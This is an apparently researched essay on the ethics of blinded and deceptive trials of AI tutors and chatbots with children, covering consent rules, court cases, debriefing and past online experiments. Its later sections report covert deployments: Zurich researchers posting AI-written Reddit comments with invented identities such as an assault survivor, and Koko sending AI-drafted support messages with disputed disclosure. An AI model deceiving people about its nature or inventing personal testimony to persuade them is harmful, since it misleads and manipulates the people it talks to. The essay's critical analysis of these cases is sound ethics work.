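Some questions probably meet the condition, such as whether children confide more in a tutor they believe is human. But the proposal must still satisfy the condition on rights and welfare. SACHRP suggested asking whether the people concerned would generally object if they knew about the waiver and its purpose. Researchers can investigate this by describing the plan to parents whose children will not take part. SACHRP also wanted a good reason why the study could not use people who can consent.

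### Whose daily life is the standard?

A waiver and section 404 both require minimal risk, so the definition of minimal risk is very important. The regulation measures risk against the harms of daily life but does not specify whose daily life.

On one view, a study's risks should be compared with those in the daily lives of the children who take part. If a boy already spends every evening with an unfiltered chatbot, a study that gives him the same chatbot exposes him to nothing new. This view has some appeal because it is based on the difference the research makes to him, but it also allows researchers to expose children to more danger if their lives are already dangerous. The National Academies' *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2014) reports a consensus against this approach because it distributes risk unjustly.

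SACHRP recommended comparing a study's risks with those in the daily life of normal, average, healthy children in safe environments. It also adjusted the standard for age, since a seventeen-year-old ordinarily faces risks that a two-year-old does not. When committees judge whether a study's harms are equivalent to those of daily life, they should consider how long the harms last, whether they accumulate and whether they are reversible.

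The regulation compares the probability and size of harms, and a common activity can still be harmful, so a chatbot study is not minimal risk just because many children use chatbots. AI homework help is fairly ordinary for American teenagers, but this does not show that chatbot use is ordinary for seven-year-olds, or that using a chatbot as a friend is ordinary. Under SACHRP's standard, a committee would have to ask whether a child's environment is safe if it contains the chatbot.

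An AI tutor that discusses only maths, with software screening its messages, is probably minimal risk for most twelve-year-olds. The worst likely outcome is a few weeks of poor explanations, which children also get from textbooks and parents. An open-ended companion that discusses loneliness and self-harm is much harder to place under section 404, because the harm might be rare but could be severe and irreversible.

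It also matters whether the children would have used the product anyway, because the regulation requires committees to weigh only the risks and benefits that result from the research. If a school already uses both tutors, the trial adds random assignment, concealment and data collection. If the researchers introduce a new tutor, its mistakes and inappropriate replies are risks of the research too.

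Local committees will probably have to settle these questions without much help. SACHRP's recommendations were only advisory, and HHS terminated the committee in March 2025, according to the department's *SACHRP Committee*. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that the office overseeing ethics committees shrank to about 10 staff and would need about 40 to be fully staffed. The rules may also change. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article opposed to the plan, reported in September that HHS was preparing to revise the Common Rule, including its treatment of consent and undue influence.

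### What parents cannot permit

Even well-informed parents cannot agree to everything on a child's behalf. The leading US judgment on this is the Maryland Court of Appeals' *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc.* (2001). The institute, which is associated with Johns Hopkins University, had a federal contract to compare cheaper ways of reducing lead paint hazards in Baltimore homes. It encouraged landlords to rent the partly treated homes to families with young children. Over two years it measured how much lead entered the children's blood, which the consent forms did not clearly explain. Two families sued, alleging that the institute had found lead hazards in their homes and failed to warn them in time.

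The lower courts had dismissed both cases because they found that the institute owed the children no legal duty. The Court of Appeals reversed those rulings. It held that researchers normally have a special relationship with their subjects that can create such duties, and that a consent form can be a contract. It also declared that parents cannot consent to research that offers a child no therapeutic benefit and carries "any risk of injury or damage to the health of the subject".

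Taken literally, this statement would have stopped much harmless research, since even a questionnaire carries some risk. Two months later the Maryland Court of Appeals explained that it had meant any articulable risk beyond the minimal kind found in every endeavour. It also said that its only legal conclusion was that the lower courts should not have dismissed the cases, so it is arguable how binding the statement on parents is. Judge Raker thought the court should not have addressed parents' powers, because nobody in the case had raised the issue and it was a matter for the legislature. Jack Schwartz, a lawyer, called the judgment "well-intended but flawed" and its historical comparisons unjust, though he agreed that it revealed a need for more rigorous protection of research participants.

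Federal rules leave stricter state laws in place. Section 406 permits a minor increase over minimal risk without benefit to the child, but if *Grimes* is binding on this point, parents in Maryland cannot consent to this when the risk is to the child's health. This is unlikely to affect a trial of maths tutors. It could stop a trial of a companion chatbot with healthy teenagers if earlier tests showed that the chatbot sometimes encouraged self-harm. The researchers might argue that the chatbot also relieves loneliness, but they would need evidence. The *Grimes* court was especially critical of the Johns Hopkins ethics committee, which had suggested rewording the consent forms so that the control group appeared to benefit from the study.

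*Grimes* is also relevant to blinding because of the duty to warn. If researchers discover during a trial that one model is giving children dangerous advice, they cannot keep quiet to protect the results. In *Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc. v. Partlow* (summarised by Justia), a later case about the same kind of lead research, the court held that the institute also owed a duty of care to a child who lived with a participant but was not in the study. By analogy, researchers who send tablets home should consider participants' siblings, who may well use the tutor too.

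### When the product is a medical device

Software that claims to treat a child's ADHD or anxiety can be a medical device, though most AI tutors are not. If software is a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies its own rules, 21 CFR 50, to clinical investigations of it. These rules don't depend on federal funding, so they can bind a company that pays for its own trial.

The FDA's categories closely follow those of Subpart D, and SACHRP's *Appendix A* gives committees a single procedure for applying both. One step is to check that the research question can only be answered with children. The FDA defines minimal risk the same way as 45 CFR 46, and its draft guidance adopts SACHRP's standard of healthy children in safe environments, according to HHS.

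The FDA has no exemption for normal educational practices, so a company cannot avoid review by testing an ADHD game in a classroom. The FDA also had no general waiver of consent for minimal-risk studies until January 2024.

STARS-ADHD, the trial that compared AKL-T01 with a word game, shows how the categories would apply to a blinded device trial. The children who received AKL-T01 might have benefited from it. The word game was only a control, so if a committee judged it separately, the rules would allow it to pose no more than a minor increase over minimal risk. Some children had to stop taking medication before the trial, and the committee would have to judge that separately too. The word game posed very little risk, but several weeks without medication might pose more, even for children whose medication was not working well.

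### Two maths tutors and 800 twelve-year-olds

Suppose a university receives an HHS grant to compare two AI maths tutors in several middle schools. It randomly assigns 800 pupils aged 12 to one tutor or the other for ten weeks. Families know the names of both models but not which one their child has. Both tutors look the same, refuse to discuss anything except maths and guide pupils towards answers instead of stating them. In the first week, the researchers ask a few randomly chosen pupils which model they think they have. At the end, the pupils take a test without AI and fill in a short questionnaire.

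The study is research with human subjects, and Subpart D applies because HHS funds it. The tutoring and the test might be exempt if the schools already use AI tutors. The questionnaire and the question about the model probably aren't exempt, so the study needs a committee's approval. The exemption for benign interventions doesn't cover research with twelve-year-olds.

The committee would then consider the risk. The researchers can cite the limits on what the tutors discuss, the software that screens conversations, and results from earlier tests with older users. If the committee finds these sufficient, the trial fits section 404. If one of the tutors simply gave out answers, the evidence from Türkiye would count against it, and the committee might ask for guardrails or review the trial under section 405 instead.

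No waiver or alteration is necessary. The form can name both companies, explain that pupils are assigned to one at random, and say when families will learn the result. It should also mention that pupils can carry on with ordinary homework instead. One parent's permission is enough. Most twelve-year-olds can understand the explanation, so the committee should require their assent, and a pupil who says no stays out whatever her parents want. The researchers may ask the pupils at school first and then send the form home with those who are interested. HHS accepts this order for some minimal-risk studies.

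Suppose the researchers ask to leave one company's name off the form because many parents distrust the company and would refuse, making the sample unrepresentative. Those refusals could limit how well the results apply to other families, but they would not bias the comparison between the tutors, because parents refuse before their children are randomly assigned to an arm. The trial can go ahead with the name on the form, so leaving it off fails the practicability condition. And if the name would lead many parents to refuse, a reasonable parent would clearly want to know it.

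## What can parents and children agree to when something is hidden?

A patient in a blinded drug trial can reasonably agree not to know which treatment she is taking, because she is told the possible treatments, the chance of each and the side effects to expect. Um calls this kind of disclosure disjunctive informing. If she can't accept the possibility of three months on a placebo, she can decline to take part.

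Families can agree to a blinded chatbot trial if researchers name every model, give the chance of getting each and describe the known risks. The chances matter because a parent might accept a one-in-ten chance of a chatbot that tends to give answers away, but not a one-in-two chance. The agreement covers only the named models, so researchers have to ask families again if they want to add a new one halfway through the term.

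Blinded chatbot trials differ from drug trials in two ways that affect what researchers should disclose. Patients who know about the placebo may suspect that they are getting nothing useful, which can affect the results. Won, Bang and Lee (2022), in *Effect of Partial vs Full Disclosure of Potential Assignment to Placebo*, cite an earlier review suggesting that trials may find larger effects if they tell participants less about the placebo. Children in a trial of two working chatbots have no such reason for doubt. But a drug usually reaches a large trial after smaller ones have recorded its side effects, while a new model may never have been studied with children. If so, researchers should tell parents that nobody yet knows how it affects children.

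### Agreeing to an unspecified secret

Researchers can't use a list of models when they want to hide the comparison itself (step 2 of the scale), because the list would reveal it. For studies that must mislead people, Miller and colleagues propose authorised deception, which extends authorised concealment to false statements. The consent form states that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed some aspects of the study because they could not otherwise get valid results. It adds that an independent ethics committee has checked the description of the major risks and benefits, and that the researchers will explain the misdescribed aspects at the end. Participants don't know which statements are false when they decide whether to join, but they can refuse to take part in a study that uses deception.

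The few experiments on such warnings should reassure researchers who worry about putting people off or making them suspicious. In 1974 Holmes and Bennett falsely told psychology students that they would receive painful electric shocks. Some had heard beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception, but this made no difference to their anxiety, pulse or breathing. In 1986 Wiener and Erker gave 68 students transcripts from a rape trial and told some of them the wrong verdict. A warning that they might be misinformed did not change how they assigned responsibility. *The Acceptability of Deception in Pediatric Research* reports that authorised deception affected neither the placebo effect nor recruitment in Martin and Katz's placebo experiment with adults.

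These results are weaker than they look. With about 34 students in each group, Wiener and Erker could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, far larger than the usual effect of an AI tutor. The psychology students may also have expected deception without any warning. If a warning did reduce enrolment, Miller and colleagues would take that as a sign that people don't want to be deceived, and so as a reason to doubt that researchers should deceive them without warning. That seems right, because the families who would refuse are the ones an unannounced deception would wrong.

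Um objects that a general warning tells people too little. Someone who agrees to be misled about "certain aspects" of a study has not considered the particular deception and might have refused it. *Placebo response mitigation with a participant-focused psychoeducational procedure* describes a study in which psychiatric patients were told they had a 50% chance of receiving an experimental antidepressant, but all of them got a placebo for two weeks. The consent form mentioned that there would be some deception, and the researchers explained it fully afterwards. Even so, a patient who would accept being misled about the purpose of a questionnaire might object strongly to having no chance of treatment.

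Wendler and Miller reply that participants never know everything about a study. Um accepts this but thinks researchers can often say more without spoiling the results, by naming the subject of the deception and leaving out its content. Poker players agree that their opponents may bluff about their cards, but not that they may hide an extra card in a sleeve. In a trial like that of MAIKE, the Swiss writing chatbot, researchers could tell families that they are withholding one fact about how they set up the chatbot, but that they are not withholding anything about the risks, the data or who writes the replies.

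This is less useful at step 3. Once researchers say they are hiding who or what is replying, most parents will guess that it could be a person or an AI, so the researchers may as well tell them that.

It is hard to predict which families would object. In the interviews for *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, only one person, a psychiatrist, thought deception was always wrong in research, but the participants disagreed about whether any of the proposed uses was acceptable. A school can expect its parents to be similarly divided.

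### When parents know and the child does not

Researchers can also tell the parents everything and keep the secret only from the child. White, Klein and colleagues (2016), in *Putting Ostracism into Perspective*, did this with Cyberball, a computer game in which a child appears to play catch with two other players over the internet. The computer controls both players, and after a friendly start they almost stop throwing the ball to the child. The first experiment involved 36 five-year-olds, and the second involved 35 children aged 4 to 8, 20 of whom had an anxiety disorder.

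White and colleagues explained everything to the parents at the laboratory before the child played. No parents withdrew in the first experiment, and the second followed the same steps. Instead of debriefing the children, the researchers gave them a last game in which the imaginary players threw them the ball most of the time. They considered this more suitable for five-year-olds.

None of the 36 families refused, but this is weak evidence that parents accept such studies. The families came from a list of volunteers for research on child development, and they were already at the laboratory, where it is awkward to refuse. Even without these biases, the result would be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 8%.

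Children excluded from the game for no apparent reason thought worse of the other players' intentions than children who were told that a loose cable was to blame (4.1 against 2.6 on a seven-point scale). The last game may have cheered them up, but it did not correct their belief that two real children had shut them out. That probably matters little after a short game with strangers. It would matter more if a child had spent a term confiding in an AI tutor she took for a person, because she would not learn from a friendly final session that an AI had been replying.

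Older children can usually be told the truth. *The Acceptability of Deception in Pediatric Research* followed up a study of memory for pain in children aged 8 to 12. The researchers had told some children they would have to give a speech and do difficult arithmetic in front of judges, and others they would watch a nature video. While they waited, the children held a hand in cold water. Nobody then had to give the speech or watch the video. The parents knew this from the start. About a month later, the researchers told the children, with their parents present.

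About two and a half years later, 94 of the children and their parents answered questions by telephone. Only 13 children mentioned the deception without a prompt, and only three rated their anger at learning of it above 5 out of 10. However, 16 still had a poor understanding of why the researchers had misled them. Of the parents, 81% thought their child would have taken part even after a warning about deception. The other 19% did not, which is a good reason to give the warning.

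The deception was mild, and the children who had dreaded the speech were relieved at the end. The researchers also misled every child, so they could not compare these children's trust with that of children who had not been misled. A child who learns that a trusted tutor was an AI might react quite differently.

If only the parents know what is hidden, they also have to keep it from their children at home. In the pain study, researchers kept parents and children apart during the laboratory visits, but a homework trial may last ten weeks. Sooner or later a child will ask whether her tutor is a real person, and her parent must then either lie or end the blinding. The simplest remedy is to tell parents and children the same things. At step 1, neither knows which model the child has, so the parent can answer truthfully and can't reveal it by accident.

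Teenagers may also object that they can often understand a study as well as their parents can. The law in England and Wales recognises this for medical treatment, as Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) describe in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*. A child under 16 may consent for herself if she has enough understanding and maturity, a standard known as Gillick competence. The law presumes that 16- and 17-year-olds can consent. These rules don't govern chatbot trials, and parents or courts can sometimes override a young person's refusal of treatment. But if a fifteen-year-old may be able to consent to an operation, it is hard to see why she shouldn't be told that a homework trial compares two models.

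Um's argument supports the same conclusion. If the right not to be deceived belongs to the person who would be deceived, parents may have to decide for a five-year-old who cannot, but their agreement does not replace that of a teenager who is able to decide.

### What children understand at different ages

Young children can often understand what will happen in a study before they understand its purpose. *Child's assent in research* describes an experiment by Abramovitch and colleagues with 21 five- and six-year-olds. Most could explain reasonably well what the researchers would do, but only 10% understood the study's purpose. Burke and colleagues found that 73% of six- to nine-year-olds understood the purpose of a medical study, although only 24% could define the word "research". Adults did better, but 28% couldn't define it either.

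Children's understanding of research seems to improve at around 11. *Consent to research participation* reports that most of a group of German pupils aged 10 to 16 understood that chance would decide who got a medicine and who got a placebo, and that they could refuse or withdraw. It also cites earlier findings that children under nine probably lack the understanding needed for assent, and that those over about 11 are likely to be competent to consent to research.

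Age is only a rough guide to what a child understands, though. In *because I am something special*, researchers tested how well 19 children and adolescents understood an ADHD trial. Ten understood it very well, seven had some gaps, and two had a completely insufficient understanding.

There is less evidence on whether children understand blinding than on whether they understand randomization. Knowing that chance decides which group a child joins is different from knowing that researchers will keep the group secret. Blinding may be easier to explain, since most young children know what a secret is.

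A child may be able to agree or refuse to take part even if she can't understand the risks, according to Roth-Cline and Nelson, cited in *Children’s Understanding of Informed Assents in Research Studies*. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing computational thinking in early childhood*, took this approach in a trial of learning apps with children aged 4 to 6. They gave the parents a full written explanation. They used pictures to tell the children that they would play tablet games during class, and asked whether they wanted to. A child who later refused, walked away or stopped joining in did not have to continue. A child who keeps closing a chatbot may also be trying to leave the study, so someone should ask her whether she wants to stop.

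Researchers can improve children's understanding of a study by asking questions as they explain it. *Improving assent in health research* describes an experiment in which 177 children aged 7 to 12 heard about several studies. Children who answered questions after each description better understood the studies' purposes and benefits, but not their risks. Researchers may therefore need to explain risks a second time.

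Children of different ages also want to know different things. In *The importance of applying the statement of assent to children and adolescents*, younger patients mostly asked whether a laser treatment would hurt, while those aged 13 to 17 asked about the steps of the study. One teenager said, "I don't want to be a guinea pig", and agreed to take part only after hearing that researchers had already used the laser with other young people. Someone invited to test a chatbot might well ask whether anyone her age has tried it, and she deserves a truthful answer even if the answer is no.

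### Explaining afterwards and deleting data

Debriefing is simple after a trial at step 1. Once the last test is over, researchers tell each family which model the child had and how the two compared. They should tell all the families at the same time, because a pupil who finds out early can help her classmates work out which model they had.

Researchers who mislead a child also have to correct her false belief, which can be difficult. *The Acceptability of Deception in Pediatric Research* cites a study by Hurley and Underwood in which most eight-year-olds struggled to understand how the researchers had deceived them and were still confused after the debriefing, though their trust in the researchers did not suffer. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues, adolescents kept their opinions of how well they had performed even after learning that their test results were invalid. So if a weak tutor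 has convinced a child that she is bad at fractions, telling her which model she had may not be enough, and she may also need some good lessons.

Researchers rarely report whether debriefing works. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* reviewed 39 Cyberball studies published in 2021. Thirty-three either did not mention debriefing or gave no details of it, and none reported how effective it was. After an AI trial, researchers could easily check this by asking each child a week later who or what had written the replies.

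Debriefing is also when families can decide whether to withdraw their data. *The Acceptability of Deception in Pediatric Research* recommends giving this choice to children as well as their parents, and treats a large number of withdrawals as a sign that the deception was a mistake. Researchers should report the number of withdrawals in each arm, because the comparison may be biased if most come from one arm.

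Withdrawal has limits that families should hear about before they agree. Researchers can delete a child's conversations only if they can find them. Wang and Liu stored app records under random codes without names, which protects privacy. But unless someone keeps a list linking codes to children, nobody can later find one child's records. Researchers also cannot recall results they have already published.

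The problem is worse if a company has used the conversations to train a model. Training makes small changes to the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, in response to examples. Deleting a conversation afterwards does not reverse those changes, and no particular number contains a child's contribution. The surest way to remove it is to retrain a copy saved before the training, leaving the conversation out, which a company is unlikely to do for one child. Researchers have developed methods to make models "unlearn" specific data, but it is hard to prove that no trace remains.

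A promise to delete everything on request could be false if the company has already trained a model on the trial's conversations. The best solution is to keep those conversations out of training. If the company wants to train on them, it should ask for separate permission, let families refuse without losing their place in the trial, and wait until the deadline for withdrawing data has passed.

### When both options are already in use

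A family may know both options without knowing what risks each carries. This was the issue in SUPPORT, a trial that enrolled about 1,300 extremely premature infants between 2004 and 2009. Too much oxygen can blind such infants, and doctors feared that too little might damage their brains or kill them. The hospitals normally kept the infants' blood oxygen saturation between 85% and 95%. The researchers randomly assigned each infant to the lower part of that range (85–89%) or the upper part (91–95%). Because both were standard care, the consent form template stated that there was "no predictable increase in risk for your baby".

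Among survivors, 8.6% of the low-oxygen group developed severe eye disease, compared with 17.9% of the high-oxygen group. But 19.9% of the low-oxygen group died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% of the high-oxygen group (p = 0.04).

In March 2013 HHS found that the consent forms broke the rules by not describing the foreseeable risks of blindness, neurological damage and death. The form at the University of Alabama at Birmingham listed less eye disease as a possible benefit of lower oxygen. The only risk it listed for this part of the trial was damage to the skin under the sensor.

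According to *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*, the trial's defenders included the journal editor who published the results, many bioethicists and the heads of government funding agencies. They argued that researchers could not have foreseen any additional risk because all the treatment was within usual care. Relias Media's *SUPPORT study that started controversy was complicated* adds that infants in both groups died less often than infants outside the trial. That comparison is weak because the infants who enrolled may have been healthier to begin with. It also doesn't measure the risk of being in one group rather than the other.

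The critics' best argument is that joining the trial changed the care an infant was likely to receive. OHRP (2013), the HHS office responsible for protecting research participants, accepted that the design was ethical, but it pointed to one hospital that normally aimed for 88–94%. An infant who joined the trial there had a more than one-in-four chance of being treated at 85–88%, which would otherwise have been unlikely. Random assignment replaces the choice doctors make for each patient within the accepted range.

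OHRP also said that researchers don't have to disclose every theoretical risk, or any risk that taking part cannot change. The consent form for a similar trial in New Zealand warned that too little oxygen might increase the risk of death, and OHRP thought such wording would probably have been enough to disclose the risks of death and brain damage.

OHRP's *Draft Guidance on Disclosing Reasonably Foreseeable Risks in Research* (2014) generalized this reasoning. Researchers should generally tell participants about a risk if the study is designed to measure it and joining the study changes some participants' exposure to it. The guidance is still a draft, and HHS did not close its investigation of SUPPORT until May 2025.

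An AI tutor is far less dangerous than the wrong level of oxygen, but the same principle applies. Even if a school has approved both chatbots, a pupil who would normally use one may get the other. If researchers want to know whether one of them leaves pupils worse at working alone, they should tell parents that it could, not just that the school has approved both. If earlier tests found that one model gives away more answers, the researchers should say which one. This may help an observant family guess which model their child has, but the researchers should accept that risk.

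### Specimen wording

Suppose researchers are comparing two AI maths tutors, Maple and Cedar, in a ten-week trial at step 1. They could give a parent this explanation:

> We are comparing two AI tutors, Maple (made by Company A) and Cedar (made by Company B), to find out which teaches maths better. A computer will choose one for your child at random, with an equal chance of each. An AI writes all the replies. Both tutors make mistakes, and your child may learn less with one than with the other. In earlier tests, Cedar gave away answers more often. You, your child and the teachers will not know which tutor your child has until we tell you on 1 July, or sooner if your child's safety requires it. Trained staff may read conversations that our software flags as worrying. You or your child can say no, or stop at any time, and your child will do ordinary homework instead. This will not affect any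 marks. Until 1 August, you can ask us to delete your child's data. After that, we will have used it in our results. Nobody will use the data to train an AI.

A 14-year-old should get the same facts in fewer words:

> We're testing two AI maths tutors, Maple from Company A and Cedar from Company B. You'll get one of them for ten weeks, and a computer will pick which one at random, like a coin toss. We won't tell you, your parents or your teachers which one you have until 1 July, because knowing could change how you use it. You'll always be talking to an AI, never a person. It will sometimes be wrong, and one tutor may turn out worse than the other. Cedar gave away answers more often in earlier tests. Staff may read a chat if our software flags it as worrying. You can say no even if your parents say yes, and you can stop whenever you like without losing marks. You have until 1 August to ask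 us to delete your data, and nobody will use it to train an AI.

An adult should read the explanation aloud to an eight-year-old. Indiana Tech's *Assent to Be in a Research Study*, a template for ages 7 to 12, begins with simple questions such as why the researcher is doing the study. For a blinded trial, it is also important to make clear that the researchers are keeping a secret and the child isn't, since no child should think that she has to hide what a chatbot tells her:

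> We have two computer programs that help with maths, called Maple and Cedar. They are not people. We want to find out which one helps children more. We will pick one for you by chance, like tossing a coin. We won't tell you which one you have until the summer. Your family and your teacher don't know either. You don't have to keep any secrets. You can tell anyone what the helper says, and if it upsets you, we want you to tell a grown-up straight away. Sometimes it will get things wrong. You can say no, or start and then stop, and nobody will be cross. Would you like to try it?

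## What do earlier experiments on internet users show?

Companies and researchers have often experimented on internet users without asking for this kind of agreement. Four of these experiments became public controversies. Facebook changed which of their friends' posts users saw, the publisher Pearson added motivational messages to learning software, the support service Koko let volunteers send messages drafted by AI, and researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on Reddit. None of the experiments was designed to study children, although Facebook's and Koko's participants probably included some. Because the experimenters hid different things and took different risks, comparing the four helps show whether critics object to concealment itself or to something that often comes with it.

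### Experiments that users did not know about

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment that tested whether moods spread through text alone. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the main list of posts people see when they open the site, for 689,003 users. Its software left out some posts containing positive words for some users, and some containing negative words for others. Each such post had a chance of between 10% and 90% of not appearing when the user opened the feed. Two control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages, but they had no reason to look for them there.

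The effects on what people wrote were tiny. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per thousand. The average participant wrote roughly 200 words that week, so this was about one fewer positive word for every five people. The software also ignored context, and would have counted "happy" as positive in "I am not happy". This is weak evidence that anyone felt worse, though a small average could hide a larger effect on a few people who were already depressed. Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, which was a larger effect and a useful finding for a company that depends on people posting.

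Minors probably took part. Kramer and colleagues give only one condition for selection, that a person viewed Facebook in English. Facebook accepted users from the age of 13 and chose participants at random by user number, so it would be surprising if none of the nearly 700,000 participants were under 18. Weinstein, in *Facebook apparently added "research" to their terms of service*, passed on a Forbes article under a heading that the study "may have included children", but this adds little evidence. Facebook could have excluded minors, as it did in its 2010 experiment on voting in the United States, which involved only users aged 18 and over.

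Nobody outside Facebook seems to have reviewed the experiment before it began. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics committee did not need to review his part because he had access only to the results, after Facebook had run the experiment. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, and according to a later correction, Guillory was Hancock's graduate student at Cornell at the time. If academics can design an experiment, leave a company to run it and then analyse the results, their university can avoid reviewing the experiment while there is still time to protect participants.

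The arrangement confused even well-informed people. The Princeton psychologist Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, told the Atlantic that the authors had said their local committee had approved the experiment. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment* (Robinson Meyer, 2014) reports that she later called it "an open ethical question" and admitted to being a little creeped out. In *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, Yarkoni (2014) conceded that he had defended the study assuming a committee had approved it, and that this might not have happened.

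Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. The version in force in January 2012 did not mention research. *In re* (2014), a page by the US campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), shows that Facebook added the word four months after the experiment. Even if the policy had mentioned research, users would not have learned about this study from it.

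EPIC complained to the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission. A senator asked for an investigation, and the Irish and British data protection authorities made inquiries. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that the company might not have respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. Kramer wrote that the benefits of the research might not have justified the anxiety it caused. In October 2014 Facebook announced new research guidelines. EPIC (2014) considered them an improvement, but one that still left questions about experiments by advertising companies.

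Pearson's experiment was closer to a trial of a homework app. In spring 2017, 9,298 students at 165 US colleges took part while learning to program with the company's MyLab Programming software. Pearson randomly assigned whole colleges to one of three versions of the software. One added "growth-mindset" messages, which encourage students to see ability as something that comes with practice. Another told students how many attempts a problem might take, for example that some people had tried it 26 times. The third had no special messages. Herold (2018), in *Pearson Tested 'Social-Psychological' Messages in Learning Software, With Mixed Results*, reports that Pearson asked neither the colleges nor the students for consent, and mentions no ethics committee.

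Students without messages attempted 212 problems, compared with 174 for those who received growth-mindset messages and 156 for those who heard about other people's attempts. But the growth-mindset group finished more of the problems they started and were more likely to solve a problem after getting it wrong. Kristen DiCerbo, a Pearson vice president, said that differences in how instructors used the software might explain some of these results, which is plausible because Pearson randomised colleges rather than individual students. If 15% of the variation in results lay between colleges, the experiment would have been only about as informative as one that randomised 1,000 students individually.

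DiCerbo described the experiment as product improvement, a way to find out whether the messages worked before Pearson gave them to everyone. The results support that argument, because a friendly message may have reduced how much students practised, and Pearson would probably not have found this out if it had added the messages for all its customers. Ben Williamson, who studied educational data at the University of Stirling, objected to the lack of consent and to "low-level psychological experimentation" that students might not know about, though nobody suggested that the messages were dangerous.

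Both experiments belong at step 4 of the scale, because the users did not know there was an experiment. The reports on the two experiments describe no false statements to users, apart from Facebook's later claim that users had consented.

### Not knowing whether an AI wrote the message

Koko connects people who want emotional support with volunteers who write back to them. For a few days in October 2022, it let volunteers edit, send or reject replies drafted by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. About 4,000 people received messages written at least partly by the model. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that 30,000 AI-assisted messages were sent, whereas *Discord's Kokobot Triggers an Ethics Controversy* reports that volunteers could use the AI for 30,000 posts and did so about half the time.

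Whether recipients knew about the AI is also disputed. In January 2023 Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, wrote on Twitter that people had rated AI-assisted messages more highly than messages written by humans alone, but that the approach failed once people learned that a machine had helped write them. Many readers concluded that Koko had hidden the AI from people in distress and told them later. Morris then said that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He said that Koko explained the AI when users joined and that each message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

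If Morris's correction is right, the experiment does not show that Koko's users disliked AI-written support once they knew about it, although Vu and colleagues cite it as evidence that they did. The higher ratings are also hard to interpret because volunteers chose when to use a draft. They may have used drafts for easier requests, or the more conscientious volunteers may have used them more.

Koko's place on the scale depends on the same dispute. If every message carried the note, users knew about the AI but apparently not that they were in an experiment, which is step 4. If some messages lacked it, Koko also hid whether an AI was involved, as at step 3. The note was brief, and a distressed person might not have understood from it that a language model had written the whole reply. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) also notes that Koko promised "real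 people". A volunteer did approve each message, but the phrase could mislead someone in the same way as the "real person" reply that the LearnLM researchers wrote for their model.

No ethics committee reviewed the experiment, and Morris said it was exempt from informed consent. The only way to opt out was not to read the message, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). That is a poor choice to offer someone who has just asked for help. The Boston psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that companies should "overly disclose" what they are doing when they use technology outside the standard of care, especially with vulnerable people. Koko described most of its more than 2 million users as adolescents, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Some of the 4,000 were therefore probably minors, but the reports do not give their ages.

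Koko was also involved in a trial with people in crisis, which is easy to confuse with this one. It compared the usual response, a referral to a crisis line, with a short online exercise meant to make people more willing to use such help. Critics objected to the lack of proper consent. Headlines described the participants as suicidal teens, while one news report gave their ages as 18 to 25. Both can be true, because 18- and 19-year-olds are teenagers but in most places are also adults who can consent for themselves. Without evidence of younger participants, it would be wrong to cite this trial as an experiment on children.

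The Zurich researchers went furthest in misleading people. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their opinions, to test how well an AI could change people's minds. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and its users believed they were debating other people. Some of the comments included invented personal histories. A moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that the accounts had posed as a black man and a survivor of sexual assault.

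Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* records that the researchers read the comments before posting them to check that they were not harmful or unethical. The comments still contained invented personal histories. A user who changed her mind about sexual violence because a supposed survivor disagreed with her had relied on invented testimony. The experiment is at step 4 because users did not know about it, but it also hid what step 3 hides and added outright lies.

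The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that the AI's comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human comments did. The human comments came from ordinary users who chose when to reply, so this was not a randomised comparison of people with machines. The researchers later decided not to publish the results.

Unlike the other three experiments, this one had gone to a university ethics committee beforehand. A spokeswoman confirmed to Ho (2025) of the Washington Post that the committee had reviewed the wider project, which included the chatbot study and three others. But the committee could only give advice. It had recommended informing participants as far as possible and following the platform's rules, and the researchers did not follow this advice, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The university gave the study's leader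 a formal warning. It also told 404 Media that the committee planned stricter reviews and would coordinate with online communities before future experiments (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

The researchers argued that persuasive AI is a threat worth understanding and that the study's benefits outweighed its risks. This argument deserves some weight, because people who want to manipulate a forum will not ask for permission, and users who know they are debating an AI may react differently. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who had not consented. Such a test may be less realistic, because people are not defending their own opinions in a real debate. Even so, the Zurich researchers could have studied persuasion on the forum without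 inventing a sexual assault.

### What people objected to

The table compares the four experiments on the points that critics raised most often.

| Experiment | Step | False statements to users | Way to refuse | Main risk | Outside review beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4 | None reported | None | Lower mood | None reported |
| Pearson | 4 | None reported | None | Less practice | None reported |
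| Koko | 4, on Morris's account | Disputed | Not reading the reply | Bad support for people in distress | None |
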